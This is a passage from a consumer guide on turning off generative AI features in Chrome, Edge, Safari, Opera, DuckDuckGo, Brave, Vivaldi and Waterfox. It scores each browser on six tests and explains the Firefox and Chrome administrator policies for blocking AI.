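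TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* noted that the model is part of Enhanced Protection, an optional security mode. People who have not chosen that mode therefore lose little scam detection by turning the model off. Safe Browsing, Google's older system of warnings about dangerous sites, should keep working without it. People who use Enhanced Protection, or who look after the computer of a relative likely to fall for such scams, have a good reason to leave the model on.

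Turning off "On-device AI" also affects some page summaries, writing help and tab organising, which may use the local model, according to Thurrott. Websites can no longer use the model either. The setting doesn't remove the AI Mode button, because AI Mode uses Google's servers, not the local model, as Digital Trends points out.

### The dispute of May 2026

Google announced Gemini Nano for Chrome in 2024, but many users first heard that Chrome was downloading it in early May 2026, through the blog That Privacy Guy. Its writer, Hanff, objected that Chrome installed the 4 GB file without asking. Digital Trends quoted Hanff's complaint that Chrome treated a user's deletion of the file as "a transient state to be corrected".

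Hanff also argued that if 500 million devices received the file, the downloads alone would cause about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That is 60 grams per device, about as much as driving a car for half a kilometre, so this complaint is much weaker than the one about consent.

Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024 and that Chrome would remove it when a computer ran low on space. The company also pointed to the off switch. Android Authority reported on 8 May that Google said it had begun introducing the switch in February. *How to Disable Google's Gemini in Chrome*, published by WIRED on 7 May, gave the same steps and observed that the reaction showed how few readers had known about the file.

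Others thought the outcry was unfair. One critic called the coverage clickbait, because a help page, an administrator policy and a public question from November 2025 already explained how to stop the download. The security news site BleepingComputer had already described the setting in January 2026, in Canary, under the name "On-device GenAI". Parkinsond reposted that report in *Google Chrome now lets you turn off on-device AI model*.

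The critics were right that Google had not hidden the model, but the dates also support Hanff. The download began in 2024 and the ordinary setting came about two years later, so for most of that time a user who objected had to know about policies or flags. Even in 2026 the setting arrived unevenly. heise's *Chrome* describes it in version 147, while 快科技 reported in June that it had come with version 149. Google's answer that the file deletes itself when disk space runs out did not address consent, because the user had still never agreed to the download.

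Google also dropped its assurance that the local models send no data to its servers. Heise confirmed that the wording was still in Chrome 147 but gone from version 148, which was released during the outcry.

### How Chrome does on the six tests

The count of about ten controls comes from the steps above. Six are on the Gemini page (two preferences and four permissions), two are under AI innovations, one is under System and one is in the address bar's right-click menu. Flags for the remaining AI Mode and image buttons would add at least three more.

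| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users can reach it | partly | most controls are in the menus, but some buttons need a flag or a policy |
| One control covers every generative AI feature | fails | about ten separate controls |
| It covers later features | fails | each new feature brings its own default |
| It stops promotion | fails | users can hide some buttons, but no setting prevents new ones |
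| It deletes downloaded models and keeps them away | passes | "On-device AI" does both |
| It survives updates | partly | ordinary settings seem to last, but flags may not |

Chrome clearly passes only for the model, where its setting does what Firefox's switch does for Firefox's own models. This is Google's newest control and the one that drew the most public anger, though the January test shows that Google had started work on it before the outcry.

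Chrome differs most from Firefox on the third test. If a user went through every control in September, those choices would not have covered a feature that arrived in November. If Google releases the sidebar that is now in Canary, for instance, that user will have to find out how to remove it, and there may be no control for it at first.

There is less evidence about whether Chrome's updates turn AI features back on. Chrome Story says that when Gemini reappears, the user has usually left the button's setting on or changed the settings on a different computer. Neither cause is an update, which suggests that Chrome keeps the ordinary settings from one version to the next. The second cause also means that someone with a laptop and a desktop should go through the whole list on both.

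## How to turn off AI in Edge

Edge also has no switch that turns off all its AI features. Turning off the main ones takes up to eight changes on three settings pages, and one newer feature, Remix, stays available afterwards unless an administrator blocks it. Until May 2026, Edge had a Copilot Mode toggle that turned a large group of AI features on or off together.

### What Copilot Mode was

Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in July 2025 as an optional way of using Edge. New tabs opened with one box for chatting, searching and entering addresses, and Copilot could compare information across open tabs. In October the company added more functions and began to call Edge an "AI browser" (Microsoft, *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge*, 2025). Copilot Actions carried out multi-step tasks, such as unsubscribing from newsletters or reserving a table at a restaurant. Journeys sorted past browsing into topics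 so users could return to unfinished projects. Both were limited previews in the United States. Copilot could also use the browsing history if the user opted in separately.

One toggle switched between Copilot Mode and the "classic" experience. Turning Copilot Mode off restored the ordinary new tab page and disabled Actions and Journeys, according to Pureinfotech's *How to disable every AI feature on Microsoft Edge for Windows 11*. The Copilot toolbar button and the writing assistant had their own settings. Microsoft also listed the scareware blocker as separate from Copilot Mode. The blocker, which uses local AI to detect scam pages that take over the whole screen, was on by default on computers that could run it.

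After turning Copilot Mode off, a user who opened a new tab might still see an invitation to "Turn Microsoft Edge into your AI browser powered by GPT-5", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge Is Giving Users an Easy Way to Turn Copilot Mode Off*. Windows Report took the "Not now" button beside it as a sign that Microsoft was not forcing the mode on anyone. That is fair, but the user had just declined the mode by turning it off.

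### What changed in May 2026

Microsoft retired Copilot Mode on 13 May 2026 and built its functions into the ordinary browser. The full headline of Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge* gives the reason that "everything is Copilot Mode now". The footnotes to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) show that not everyone received every function.

| Function | Who could use it in May 2026 |
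|---|---|
| Questions about several open tabs, memory of past chats, quizzes, redesigned new tab page | everyone in countries with Copilot |
| Journeys | English-language markets on computers, the US on phones |
| Podcasts made from tabs | signed-in users, in English only |
| Writing assistant | the US |
| Browse with Copilot (formerly Copilot Actions) | Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US, on computers |

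Microsoft presented the change as giving users more control, because they could choose which functions they wanted. But users who wanted none of them now had to find a setting for each one, when previously they could turn off the whole group with one toggle.

Microsoft said in the announcement that people who had been using the mode keep early access to new features through a programme called Copilot in Edge Preview until they change this in the settings. Former users who no longer want AI can opt out there. Microsoft did not say what would happen to people who had turned the mode off.

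The Copilot settings became easier to find. Edge 148, released on 7 May, put them on one page, according to Microsoft's release notes (2026). By June that page was called "Copilot and AI" (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Guides that tell Edge users to go to "AI innovations" and turn off Copilot Mode are therefore out of date, though still easy to find. Chrome's AI settings page is also called "AI innovations", which adds to the confusion. Before the change, Windows Central complained that Edge's AI settings were spread over sub-menus such as Appearance, Languages and AI innovations. This is now only partly true, though the settings for writing help and tab organising are still elsewhere.

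### The steps on a computer

These steps come from Pureinfotech's guide, Microsoft's help pages and release notes, and some later tutorials. The page names were correct in October and November 2026, for Edge 156 to 158. Some settings appear only in certain countries or with certain accounts or subscriptions.

1. Click the three-dot menu, choose Settings, then Copilot and AI.
2. Turn off "Show Copilot button in toolbar".
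3. Turn off "Copilot new tab page".
4. Turn off "Allow Copilot to read context clues on the web".
5. Turn off "Allow Cowork to take actions on your behalf".
6. Open "Browse with Copilot" and turn off "Enable Browse with Copilot".
7. Make sure that "On-device AI" is off.
8. Choose Languages and turn off "Use writing assistance". Pureinfotech's guide has this as "Use Writing Assistant for writing on the web".
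9. Type edge://settings/privacy/services in the address bar and turn off "Let Microsoft Edge help keep your tabs organized".
10. If there is a Remix button in the toolbar, unpin it.

#### The button and the side pane

Copilot opens in a side pane when the user clicks its toolbar button. Edge's older, general-purpose sidebar needs no separate step because Microsoft has been removing it, as Windows Latest noted in March 2026.

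Step 2 only hides the button. Other ways to open Copilot may remain, such as the Copilot suggestions Edge can show in the address bar. Since version 149, Microsoft has given administrators a policy for these suggestions, but Pureinfotech's guide lists no ordinary setting for them.

#### The new tab page

Windows Latest found the Copilot new tab page on by default, but Microsoft's help guide describes it as something users can turn on if they want to try it. The default may vary between users, so readers may want to check their own settings. Windows Latest also complained that an address pasted just after opening Edge sometimes landed in the Copilot box instead of opening the site. Journeys appear on this page too, and Pureinfotech lists them among the features its steps turn off.

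#### Access to browsing data

For privacy, step 4 matters most. Microsoft says Edge may use the open page's address and title to answer even unrelated questions, such as a request for help planning a trip. Edge also uses the titles and addresses of open tabs to suggest questions when the user opens Copilot.

With context clues off, Copilot can still chat, but it cannot summarise a page or answer questions about it, and its suggestions become generic. On a work or school account, the setting may have another name. UT Dallas' help page *Microsoft Copilot Browser Customization* calls it "Allow Copilot to access browser content".

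Some users will have agreed to this access without much thought. In the European Union and China, Copilot must ask permission before it first uses information from Edge, according to *Enable or Disable Context Clues for Copilot in Microsoft Edge*. In other regions, it may only inform the user.

Turning off context clues does not delete earlier Copilot chats. If the user is signed in with a Microsoft account, Copilot keeps them until the user deletes them, and since May it has been able to refer back to them.

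#### Writing help

Edge's writing assistant sometimes shows a blue dot on the blinking cursor in a text box. Turning off "Show writing hints" removes the dot but leaves the assistant available, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Writing Assistance Blue Dot Hint on Blinking Cursor* (2026). Turning off "Use writing assistance" removes both. The assistant also suggests spelling and grammar corrections, so people who rely on Edge for those may prefer to turn off only the hints.

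#### Browse with Copilot and Remix

Browse with Copilot, which most people will not have, can navigate websites, fill in forms and put items in a shopping cart. Microsoft says in its workplace guide that Copilot does this only when the user explicitly asks, has no access to saved passwords or payment methods, and stops for confirmation before sensitive actions.

Remix changes how a web page looks in response to a typed request. For example, it can turn a recipe into a shopping list or add a summary to a long article. It does nothing until the user asks for a change, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Web Remix in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11* (2026). Users can hide its toolbar button, but only an administrator policy makes Remix unavailable.

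#### Phones

The May update also brought Copilot's tab comparison, voice and screen-sharing features to the Edge app for phones. Microsoft directs people to Edge's settings to customise them but doesn't list the steps. Someone who uses Edge on both a phone and a computer should check the settings on each device.

### Can users turn off nearly all of it?

Pureinfotech says users can turn off nearly every AI feature in Edge from the browser's settings. Windows Latest wrote in March that users cannot turn AI off completely and permanently, because Edge would keep contacting Copilot in the background.

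Pureinfotech's evidence is a list of steps with screenshots, which readers can check for themselves. The screenshots show that the settings exist and can be turned off, but not what Edge does afterwards. The list covers less than the guide's title suggests, leaving out context clues, tab organising, Remix and on-device AI. Pureinfotech wrote in an earlier article, *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet*, that users could only partly disable some of Edge's AI features.

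Windows Latest gives no evidence for its claim. It does not name the version of Edge, describe a test or show the browser's network traffic. Its only instruction is to turn off Copilot Mode under "AI innovations", which would have left several other AI features running. If the writer did see requests to Copilot, they may have come from one of those features.

Both claims could also be true. Edge could stop offering Copilot to the user but still contact a Copilot server, for example to check whether the feature is available. Many people would not want this, but it would not mean that Edge was sending the contents of their pages. To settle this, someone would have to turn off every setting in a current version of Edge and record its traffic. Until then, Pureinfotech's claim is better supported, if "turn off" means that the features stop working for the user.

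### The on-device AI setting

In October 2026 Microsoft was testing an "On-device AI" switch in Canary, its test version of Edge. Vivek (2026) noted in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI* that it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off.

It might cover several kinds of on-device model in Edge. According to Microsoft (2026), websites and extensions can use a language model called Phi-4-mini to write text or answer questions, and since Edge 148 they can also use smaller models to detect languages and translate text. In June the company was also testing a lighter language model, Aion-1.0-Instruct, and on-device speech recognition. It might also cover the scareware blocker, with the same risk as for Chrome's scam detection.

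A few days later, Brink's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge* (2026) reported that the setting is under Copilot and AI and requires Edge 158 or later. Brink says features that use local models might not work while it is off, but doesn't list those features or say whether turning the setting off deletes models that Edge has already downloaded.

Brink also lists the setting as off by default. If this is true for all users, Edge's default is more cautious than Chrome's, where the equivalent setting starts on, and most people would not need to change it in Edge.

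Microsoft may not have released the setting to the public yet. At the end of October, version 158 was still a test build and the public had version 156, according to *Latest Microsoft Edge released for Windows*. Version 158 came out on 19 November. Its release notes, which Releasebot's *Microsoft Edge Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, cover Remix and many smaller changes but do not mention on-device AI. Microsoft often introduces Edge features gradually, so some people with version 158 may have the setting while others don't. Before the setting appeared, blocking the downloads required an administrator policy, as Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* described.

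### The AI history search that Microsoft dropped

Microsoft has also given up on one AI feature, a history search it announced with Edge 138 in 2025. The search could find a page even if the user typed a synonym, a rough description or a misspelling, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Edge 138 Improves History Search with AI*. It used an on-device model that learned from the user's browsing, and Microsoft promised that this data would never leave the computer.

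Microsoft's *MC1130387*, a notice to administrators, scheduled the feature for August and September 2025. It would have its own toggle, "Enable History search assisted with AI", which would be on by default once the release was complete. Microsoft never completed the release, and on 25 June 2026 it wrote in its public roadmap that it had decided not to go ahead "at this time".

According to Okemwa's *Edge suddenly feels less bloated*, which draws on a Neowin report, many users had called the feature "creepy", and others did not trust Microsoft to keep their data on the device or saw the feature as more bloat. Microsoft apologised for the inconvenience but gave no reason, so the complaints may not have been decisive. They do show that running a model locally doesn't satisfy everyone, because some people object to software studying their history at all.

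Some users received the feature before Microsoft dropped it. Anyone who wants to check can search Edge's settings for "history search" and turn off the toggle if it is still there.

### How Edge does on the six tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users can reach it | partly | most controls are in the settings, but making Remix unavailable takes a policy |
| One control covers every generative AI feature | fails | up to eight separate toggles |
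| It covers later features | fails | each new feature has its own setting and default |
| It stops promotion | fails | users can turn off the writing hints and hide buttons, but cannot refuse promotion in general |
| It deletes downloaded models and keeps them away | unproven | "On-device AI" may do this, but the evidence so far only shows that the setting exists |
| It survives updates | uncertain | no good evidence either way |

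AI is somewhat easier to turn off in Edge than in Chrome, because most of Edge's toggles are on one page and none of the steps needs an experimental flag. Chrome handles downloaded models better, since Google has confirmed that its setting removes them. Bing has an option to hide AI answers (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search*), but it doesn't affect Edge's score because it changes search results, not the browser.

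The history search shows why Edge fails the third test. Someone who had turned off every AI setting in July 2025 could have found a new one switched on that autumn. Microsoft seems to be taking more care with "Fix an issue", a troubleshooting tool in which AI examines Edge's diagnostic data. The company has said that the tool will be opt-in and will use the data only for the current session (Cubbins, 2026, *Microsoft clarifies privacy rules for Edge’s upcoming AI 'Fix an issue' tool*). Its toggle appeared in Canary under the heading "AI Enhancements", but it controls only this tool and is not equivalent to Firefox's similarly named "Block AI enhancements".

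On the sixth test, The Windows Club warns that Edge updates sometimes turn AI features back on, but names no feature or version. The retirement of Copilot Mode is firmer evidence of a different problem, that an update can remove a setting but keep the features it controlled. Microsoft has released a new version of Edge about every two weeks since August 2026, so people who want to keep AI off should check the Copilot and AI page from time to time.

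## Safari, Opera, Brave, Vivaldi, DuckDuckGo and browsers without AI

Opera and DuckDuckGo each have one ordinary setting that turns off the browser's own AI, which makes them closer to Firefox than to Chrome or Edge. In Brave, users have to change several settings. In September 2026, Apple removed the system-wide control that used to turn off Safari's AI. Vivaldi and Waterfox have refused to build in a chatbot or page summariser.

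### Safari

Safari's AI is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system for iPhones, iPads and Macs, so its main control was always in the system settings, not in the browser. As late as August 2026, that control was a single toggle under Settings > Apple Intelligence & Siri. Turning it off also removed the on-device models, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026). It also stopped Safari's page summaries, which require Apple Intelligence on macOS Tahoe 26, the previous Mac system. People still using version 26 systems can turn off Safari's AI this way.

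#### What changed in version 27

macOS 27 (Golden Gate) no longer has the toggle, according to MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026). Users can still turn off individual features, but the models stay on the drive. The system downloads a model of several gigabytes the next time the Mac is online, and users cannot prevent it. Apple Intelligence takes up more than 30 GB on some Macs, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026). That is more than seven times the size of the Chrome model that caused the outcry in May.

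The iPhone also lost its top-level Apple Intelligence toggle in iOS 27, according to a post by the security researcher Dormann (2026) on 15 September, about a day after the release. Dormann reported that upgrading turns the features back on for people who had turned them off. This is one person's report, but it is consistent with the toggle's removal, because iOS no longer has a setting that could record their choice. Microsoft similarly retired Copilot Mode in Edge but kept its functions.

 

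#### Which AI features Safari has

Version 27 also added more AI features to Safari. MacRumors' *iOS 27* describes four on the iPhone, and Apple lists the first three for the Mac too.

| Function | What it does | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tab topics | sorts open tabs by subject | the user chooses "Automatically Create Topics" |
| Create an Extension | makes a small add-on from a typed description | the user types a request |
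| Notify Me | checks a page for changes, at most once an hour | the user sets it up for that page |
| Password repair | signs in to a site and replaces a weak or compromised password | the user taps a button in the Passwords app |

All four features run only when the user chooses to use them, so someone who ignores them will see little AI in Safari itself. Password repair deserves the most caution because it acts inside the user's accounts. On iPhones, the first three require an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so owners of older phones don't need to turn them off.

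Of the four features, only tab topics has a lasting setting. Engadget's *How to organize and group your Safari tabs in macOS 27* confirms that it is off by default. On a Mac, the setting is "Organize Tabs", under Tabs in Safari's settings. In *How to Automatically Filter Tabs in Safari*, Intriago (2026), who used a test version of iOS 27 in August, reports that the iPhone menu is behind the three-line icon in the tab view and that choosing "Never" stops the sorting.

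#### What users can still restrict

Apple's help page for macOS 27 explains how to turn off Siri AI, several kinds of summary, suggested replies in Mail and writing prompts in Journal, each in its own place. It has no entry for Safari. It does point to Screen Time, Apple's system of parental controls, which adults can also apply to themselves. Dormann gives these steps for blocking one feature in iOS 27:

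1. Open Settings and choose Screen Time.
2. Choose Content & Privacy Restrictions and turn it on.
3. Choose Siri, then Writing Assistance, then "Don't Allow".

This may remove one way to summarise web pages, since Apple's writing tools could do that in macOS 26. The steps don't mention tab topics or extensions. Dormann also tried switching from Siri AI to "Siri Classic" and found that none of the settings below it changed, so it was unclear which combination involved less AI.

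Mac users have an unofficial option called RemoveMacAI. Tsai (2026), in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, quotes its developer, Om Lahore, on how it works. The tool applies Apple's own restrictions by installing a configuration profile, a settings file of the kind employers use. It then removes the models through Apple's service and makes later downloads fail by redirecting them to a closed port on the same computer. Lahore says users can reverse all of this. The tool may suit people short of disk space, but they have to trust outside software with system settings, and a future macOS update could stop it from working.

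The technology writer John Gruber compared asking for a system-wide switch to asking for one that turns off Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search. Tsai replied that users can turn off Spotlight, and that this is a good thing. By October Gruber was more sympathetic to the complaints, noting that a dozen gigabytes matters on a Mac with 256 GB of storage and that some institutions with rules against AI were refusing macOS 27. Tsai was still adding workarounds to the post on 20 November, but had not listed an official switch.

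### Opera

Opera AI is an assistant in a side panel of Opera's three main desktop browsers, Opera One, Opera GX and Opera Air. It can summarise a page, compare the tabs in a group, find a moment in a YouTube video, analyse uploaded files and generate wallpapers. It works without an account.

Opera gives it a main switch in the ordinary settings. As of December 2026, the steps are:

1. Open Settings or the Easy Setup panel.
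2. Turn off "Opera AI".
3. If there is a separate option for ChatGPT in the sidebar, turn that off too.

Two narrower switches control the AI button in the toolbar and the prompts that appear when the user highlights text. A user who turns off the main switch can ignore both, because Opera says doing so turns off all its AI features.

The third step comes from TrishTech's *How to Disable AI Features in the Opera Browser*, which says more cautiously that the main switch disables "most" of the built-in AI. The ChatGPT option may explain the difference. Firefox's switch covers its sidebar chatbots, including ChatGPT, so Opera's switch is incomplete by that standard.

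Opera's explanation of the default is confusing. The company says that users must enable Opera AI and specifically allow it to read a page, but also that page access turns on automatically with each new chat on a website. In practice, Opera AI receives the page's content once the user types something with page access on. Users can turn this access off with a toggle at the top of the chat, but they must do so before typing. Opera says that the assistant does not receive the general browsing history.

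An assistant that runs on a server doesn't always need data about the user's tabs. According to Opera (2025), when a user asked its earlier assistant, Aria, to close certain tabs, the browser sent only the typed request to the server, then applied the returned instructions locally. This is more private than sending the list of tabs, but it would not work for a summary, which requires the text of the page.

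Opera was still adding features to Aria in March 2025, so the Opera AI switch is more recent. One user complained that Aria's process kept running after they turned off every AI setting, and that Opera downloaded the extension again when they deleted its folder. Opera has since rebuilt the assistant, so the complaint may no longer apply.

### DuckDuckGo

DuckDuckGo makes both a browser and a search engine, and has separate AI settings for each. Its chatbot, Duck.ai, appears in both. To turn it off in the browser, as of December 2026:

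1. Open Settings and choose AI Features.
2. Turn off Duck.ai.

DuckDuckGo says this completely disables Duck.ai in the browser. According to PPC Land, the option to turn it off in the settings dates from a July 2025 redesign that offered Duck.ai in several places.

The search engine needs two more changes. Under Search Settings > AI Features, the user turns off Duck.ai again, sets Search Assist (which supplies AI answers) to "Never" and selects "Save and Exit". It is simpler to search at noai.duckduckgo.com, where DuckDuckGo turns off the AI features automatically. That address also works in other browsers, so it can help a Firefox user who has blocked AI in the browser but still sees it in search results.

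DuckDuckGo promises that users can turn off or "tune down" every AI feature. This is weaker than Mozilla's promise about future features, because the control for a new DuckDuckGo feature may itself be new, and it may only reduce the AI rather than turn it off.

### Brave

Brave's assistant, Leo, has been available since version 1.60, according to *How to delete your Leo AI conversations and chat history data*. Users must agree to a notice the first time they use it. Asking Leo a question may send the content of the current page, or any highlighted text, to Brave's service. Brave says it does not collect identifiers such as the user's internet address and that nobody uses the data to train the models.

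To turn Leo off, as of December 2026:

1. Open Settings and choose Leo.
2. Turn off the options that show Leo in the sidebar, in the right-click menu and among search suggestions.
3. Turn off the storing of conversation history.
4. Click "Clear Leo data".

The last step deletes conversations stored on the device and withdraws the user's consent, so the user has to opt in again before using Leo. Chrome users can hide Gemini but cannot withdraw their consent.

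Some Brave users want to go further. The forum thread *Can I or can't I permanently remove AI from Brave?* recommends disabling the "Brave AI Chat" flag and turning off all autocomplete suggestions in the address bar. Turning off all suggestions seems excessive, since it would presumably also remove suggestions unrelated to AI, and a toggle can keep Leo out of the list, according to Brave's help page. Removing every trace of Leo takes an administrator policy, according to *Love that I can turn off LEO and AI search features*. Brave's search engine has a separate setting for its AI answers.

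### Vivaldi and Waterfox

#### Vivaldi's conditional refusal

In August 2025 Vivaldi promised not to use a large language model to add a chatbot, summariser or form-filling tool "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available". Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, argued that assistants turn exploring the web into "inactive spectatorship". The company also objected that assistants spread misinformation and take visitors away from the original publishers.

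For the last point, Vivaldi cited a Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked ordinary search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. That finding is about search pages, not browser assistants. A sidebar summary might have the same effect, or it might lead someone to read a page they would have skipped. Vivaldi users who search with Google can still see Google's summaries.

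Vivaldi has not permanently ruled out AI. It says it will use AI that serves its users without stealing intellectual property or harming privacy or the open web. The promise also leaves room for older kinds of machine learning, and Vivaldi already offers translation. People who choose Vivaldi to avoid AI are therefore relying on the company to judge when a tool meets its standards.

#### Waterfox's firmer one

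Waterfox goes further in refusing AI. Mozilla's new chief executive said in December 2025 that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser", and Kontos replied that month with "No AI* Here". The main objection was privacy, because a language model in the browser usually means a third party processes the user's browsing data. In September 2026 Kontos added that even a local model can carry a privacy risk unless the browser's developer built it from scratch, and that this position will probably never change.

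Kontos wrote the September post in response to an argument with Waterfox's users. Kontos had criticised the privacy policy for Mozilla's work with the French AI company Mistral, and had called language models useful tools that need boundaries. Some users objected to the word "useful". Kontos clarified that the browser will not include language models, but did not promise that all of its software would be written and checked without AI, which Kontos considers impossible for any major browser engine.

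#### What users give up

Waterfox includes translation, as it has for more than seven years, but not a built-in chatbot or summaries. Users can still open any chatbot as an ordinary website. Vivaldi likewise says that people can use its browser with whatever tools they like.

Security is harder to judge. Waterfox depends on Mozilla for many of its fixes, and Kontos is its only developer. These are reasons to check how quickly Waterfox passes on Mozilla's updates, but they don't show that the updates are late.

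Developers of other Firefox offshoots also have to check each new version of Firefox for AI code, which they then remove or disable. Their users don't need a switch to turn AI off, but they rely on the developers to notice every AI feature Mozilla may add.

### Browsers built around an assistant

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia are built around an AI assistant. All three use Chromium's code, so a person who ignored the assistant would have a roughly ordinary browser and little reason to choose one of these. They may still be useful to people who want to keep AI separate from the rest of their browsing. Tom's Guide's *How to disable Apple Intelligence features on macOS* mentions Atlas as a browser that people could open when they want AI after turning it off in macOS.

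### Results on the six tests

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Unproven" means there is no good evidence either way. The downloaded-model test does not apply to Opera AI, Leo or Duck.ai as described here, because they rely on servers.

| Browser | Ordinary users can reach it | One control covers everything | Covers later features | Stops promotion | Deletes models | Survives updates |
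|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari (version 27 systems) | partly | fails | fails | unproven | fails | fails, on Dormann's report |
| Opera | passes | partly, because of ChatGPT in the sidebar | unproven | unproven | does not apply | unproven |
| DuckDuckGo | passes | passes for the browser, not for search | unproven | unproven | does not apply | unproven |
| Brave | partly | fails | fails | partly | does not apply | unproven |
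| Vivaldi | no switch needed | no assistant to turn off | promised, with conditions | no assistant to promote | does not apply | depends on Vivaldi's policy |
| Waterfox | no switch needed | no assistant to turn off | promised for language models | no assistant to promote | does not apply | depends on Kontos's policy |

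## How administrators lock AI features off

A company or school can block AI in Firefox or Chrome with one administrator policy that also covers AI features added later. Edge has no equivalent policy. Chrome's policy works only through Google's cloud console, so home users can't apply it by editing the Windows Registry, although at least one published guide includes instructions for doing so.

### How a policy reaches the browser

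On Windows, an administrator can write a policy into the Registry by hand or use Group Policy, a tool for applying settings to many computers at once. Firefox also reads policies from a text file called policies.json. Another option is a cloud console, a website where the administrator chooses settings that the browser then downloads. Google's console can attach policies to a work account, so they apply on any computer where the person signs in to Chrome. According to Google, it can also attach them to an enrolled browser, where they apply even if nobody signs in.

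These routes can conflict. In Edge, policies set through Group Policy or Intune (Microsoft's device management service) override those set in the cloud console unless the administrator adds an extra Registry value, according to MMSMOA's conference slides *Microsoft Edge Management Service* (2026).

A policy is harder to undo than a setting because the user can't reverse it from the browser's menus. The Wiert Corner (2026) reproduces two ways of blocking Chrome's on-device model on Windows. The first only stores a recommended value for the current user. The second applies to the whole computer, greys out the setting, and requires administrator rights, which most employees don't have on a work computer.

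### Policies on a home computer

A home user might want a policy when the browser has no ordinary setting for a feature, as with Remix in Edge or Chrome's AI Mode button once the flags stop working. A policy can also stop others who share the computer from turning a feature back on.

Chrome's AI features can be turned off through the Registry on Windows Home, according to Pureinfotech's *How to permanently disable all Google Chrome AI features via Registry*, but Group Policy requires a Pro, Enterprise or Education edition. Policies under HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE apply to everyone who uses the computer, and those under HKEY_CURRENT_USER apply to one user.

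Several things can go wrong:

- A mistake in the Registry can make Windows unstable, so Pureinfotech advises a full backup first.
- A policy for the whole computer affects every Chrome profile and every installed version, including test builds.
- Chrome may take some time to apply the change, even after a restart.
- Pureinfotech's command for undoing the changes deletes Chrome's entire policy key. This would also remove any unrelated Chrome policies stored there, so it is safer to delete only the values added for AI.

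The most likely mistake is a wrong number, because the same value can block one Chrome feature and allow another.

### Firefox's two policies

Firefox's current policy, AIControls, has been available since version 149.0.2. It came to Firefox ESR, the slower-changing edition that many organisations use, with version 153. The policy has one key for each AI feature and a "Default" key for features without an entry of their own. Each key takes two further settings:

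- **Value** is "available" or "blocked", which mean the same as in Firefox's ordinary menus.
- **Locked** is true or false. If it is true, the user can't change the setting.

Mozilla gives this example, which blocks everything except translation:

```json
{
  "policies": {
    "AIControls": {
      "Default": { "Value": "blocked", "Locked": true },
      "Translations": { "Value": "available", "Locked": false }
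    }
  }
}
```

For each feature, Firefox uses the feature's own entry if there is one and "Default" if there isn't:

| Feature | Entry that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translations | available, and the user may block it |
| Sidebar chatbot | Default | blocked and locked |
| Smart Window | Default | blocked and locked |
| Custom widgets (from version 162) | Default | blocked and locked |

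The last row shows that "Default" covers custom widgets, even though an administrator who wrote this file in the spring would not have known about them. This works only if Mozilla adds each new feature to the policy, as it did with custom widgets in the version that introduces them. The preferences that Mozilla lists for AIControls do not include the global value behind the ordinary switch, so the policy seems to act on each listed feature separately.

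If the administrator changed "Locked" to false under "Default", AI would start out blocked but employees could turn on the features they wanted. Mozilla's other example leaves out "Default" and blocks only the sidebar chatbot and Smart Window. That would suit an employer who mainly wants to keep company data away from outside AI services, which both features rely on.

The older policy, GenerativeAI, dates from Firefox 144 and ESR 140.4. According to Mozilla's *GenerativeAI*, its "Enabled" key sets the default for the chatbot, link previews and tab groups, and each feature has its own key that can override that default. Mozilla added a key for Smart Window in version 150. The policy has no keys for translation or PDF alt text, so it blocks less than AIControls.

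Mozilla's example for GenerativeAI sets every key to true, including "Locked", so administrators who paste it unchanged would allow the AI features and stop users from turning them off. To block the features, administrators have to set "Enabled" to false.

### Chrome's general policy

Google introduced the GenAiDefaultSettings policy with Chrome 131 in November 2024, at first only for customers in a testing programme. Google's *Chrome 131 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2024) list nine other policies whose default it set at launch. Google now lists 19 features under it, seven of which exist only on ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebooks. The other twelve include Help me write, history search, tab comparison, Gemini in Chrome, AI Mode and the image search tool Google Lens.

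The policy has three values, which Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025) defines as follows:

| Value | Meaning | Who has it by default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow the feature and let Google use the data to improve its AI models | unmanaged browsers and those managed with another company's tools |
| 1 | allow the feature, but don't use the data to improve models | browsers managed through Google's Chrome Enterprise services |
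| 2 | do not allow the feature | nobody |

Value 1 therefore limits what Google does with the data. The feature still works, and Google may still receive what the user types and the content of the page in order to provide the service and prevent abuse.

#### How it relates to GeminiSettings

GeminiSettings, which controls Gemini in Chrome, uses a different scale, where 0 allows Gemini and 1 blocks it. When Gemini arrived in Chrome 137, Google named both this policy and the general one as ways to turn it off. If the administrator hasn't set GeminiSettings, Chrome follows the general policy. A general value of 0 or 1 allows Gemini and 2 blocks it, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. In an organisation, Gemini in Chrome also needs permission through a separate setting for the Gemini app, so an administrator can block it with either control.

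Administrators make exceptions by setting a feature's own policy. The code from Chromium (2024) applies the default only to covered policies that the administrator hasn't set. For example, if a company sets GenAiDefaultSettings to 2 and TabCompareSettings to 1, employees can compare tabs with AI without Google using their data to improve its models, while the other covered features stay off.

Google says the general policy applies to new features as well as existing ones, and its later release notes support this. When Google expanded AI Mode in Chrome 143, the *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* listed two ways to turn it off: setting AIModeSettings to 1 or GenAiDefaultSettings to 2. Google did the same in Chrome 144 for sharing several tabs with AI Mode. Organisations can therefore block future AI features in advance, which Chrome's ordinary settings don't allow.

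#### The on-device model

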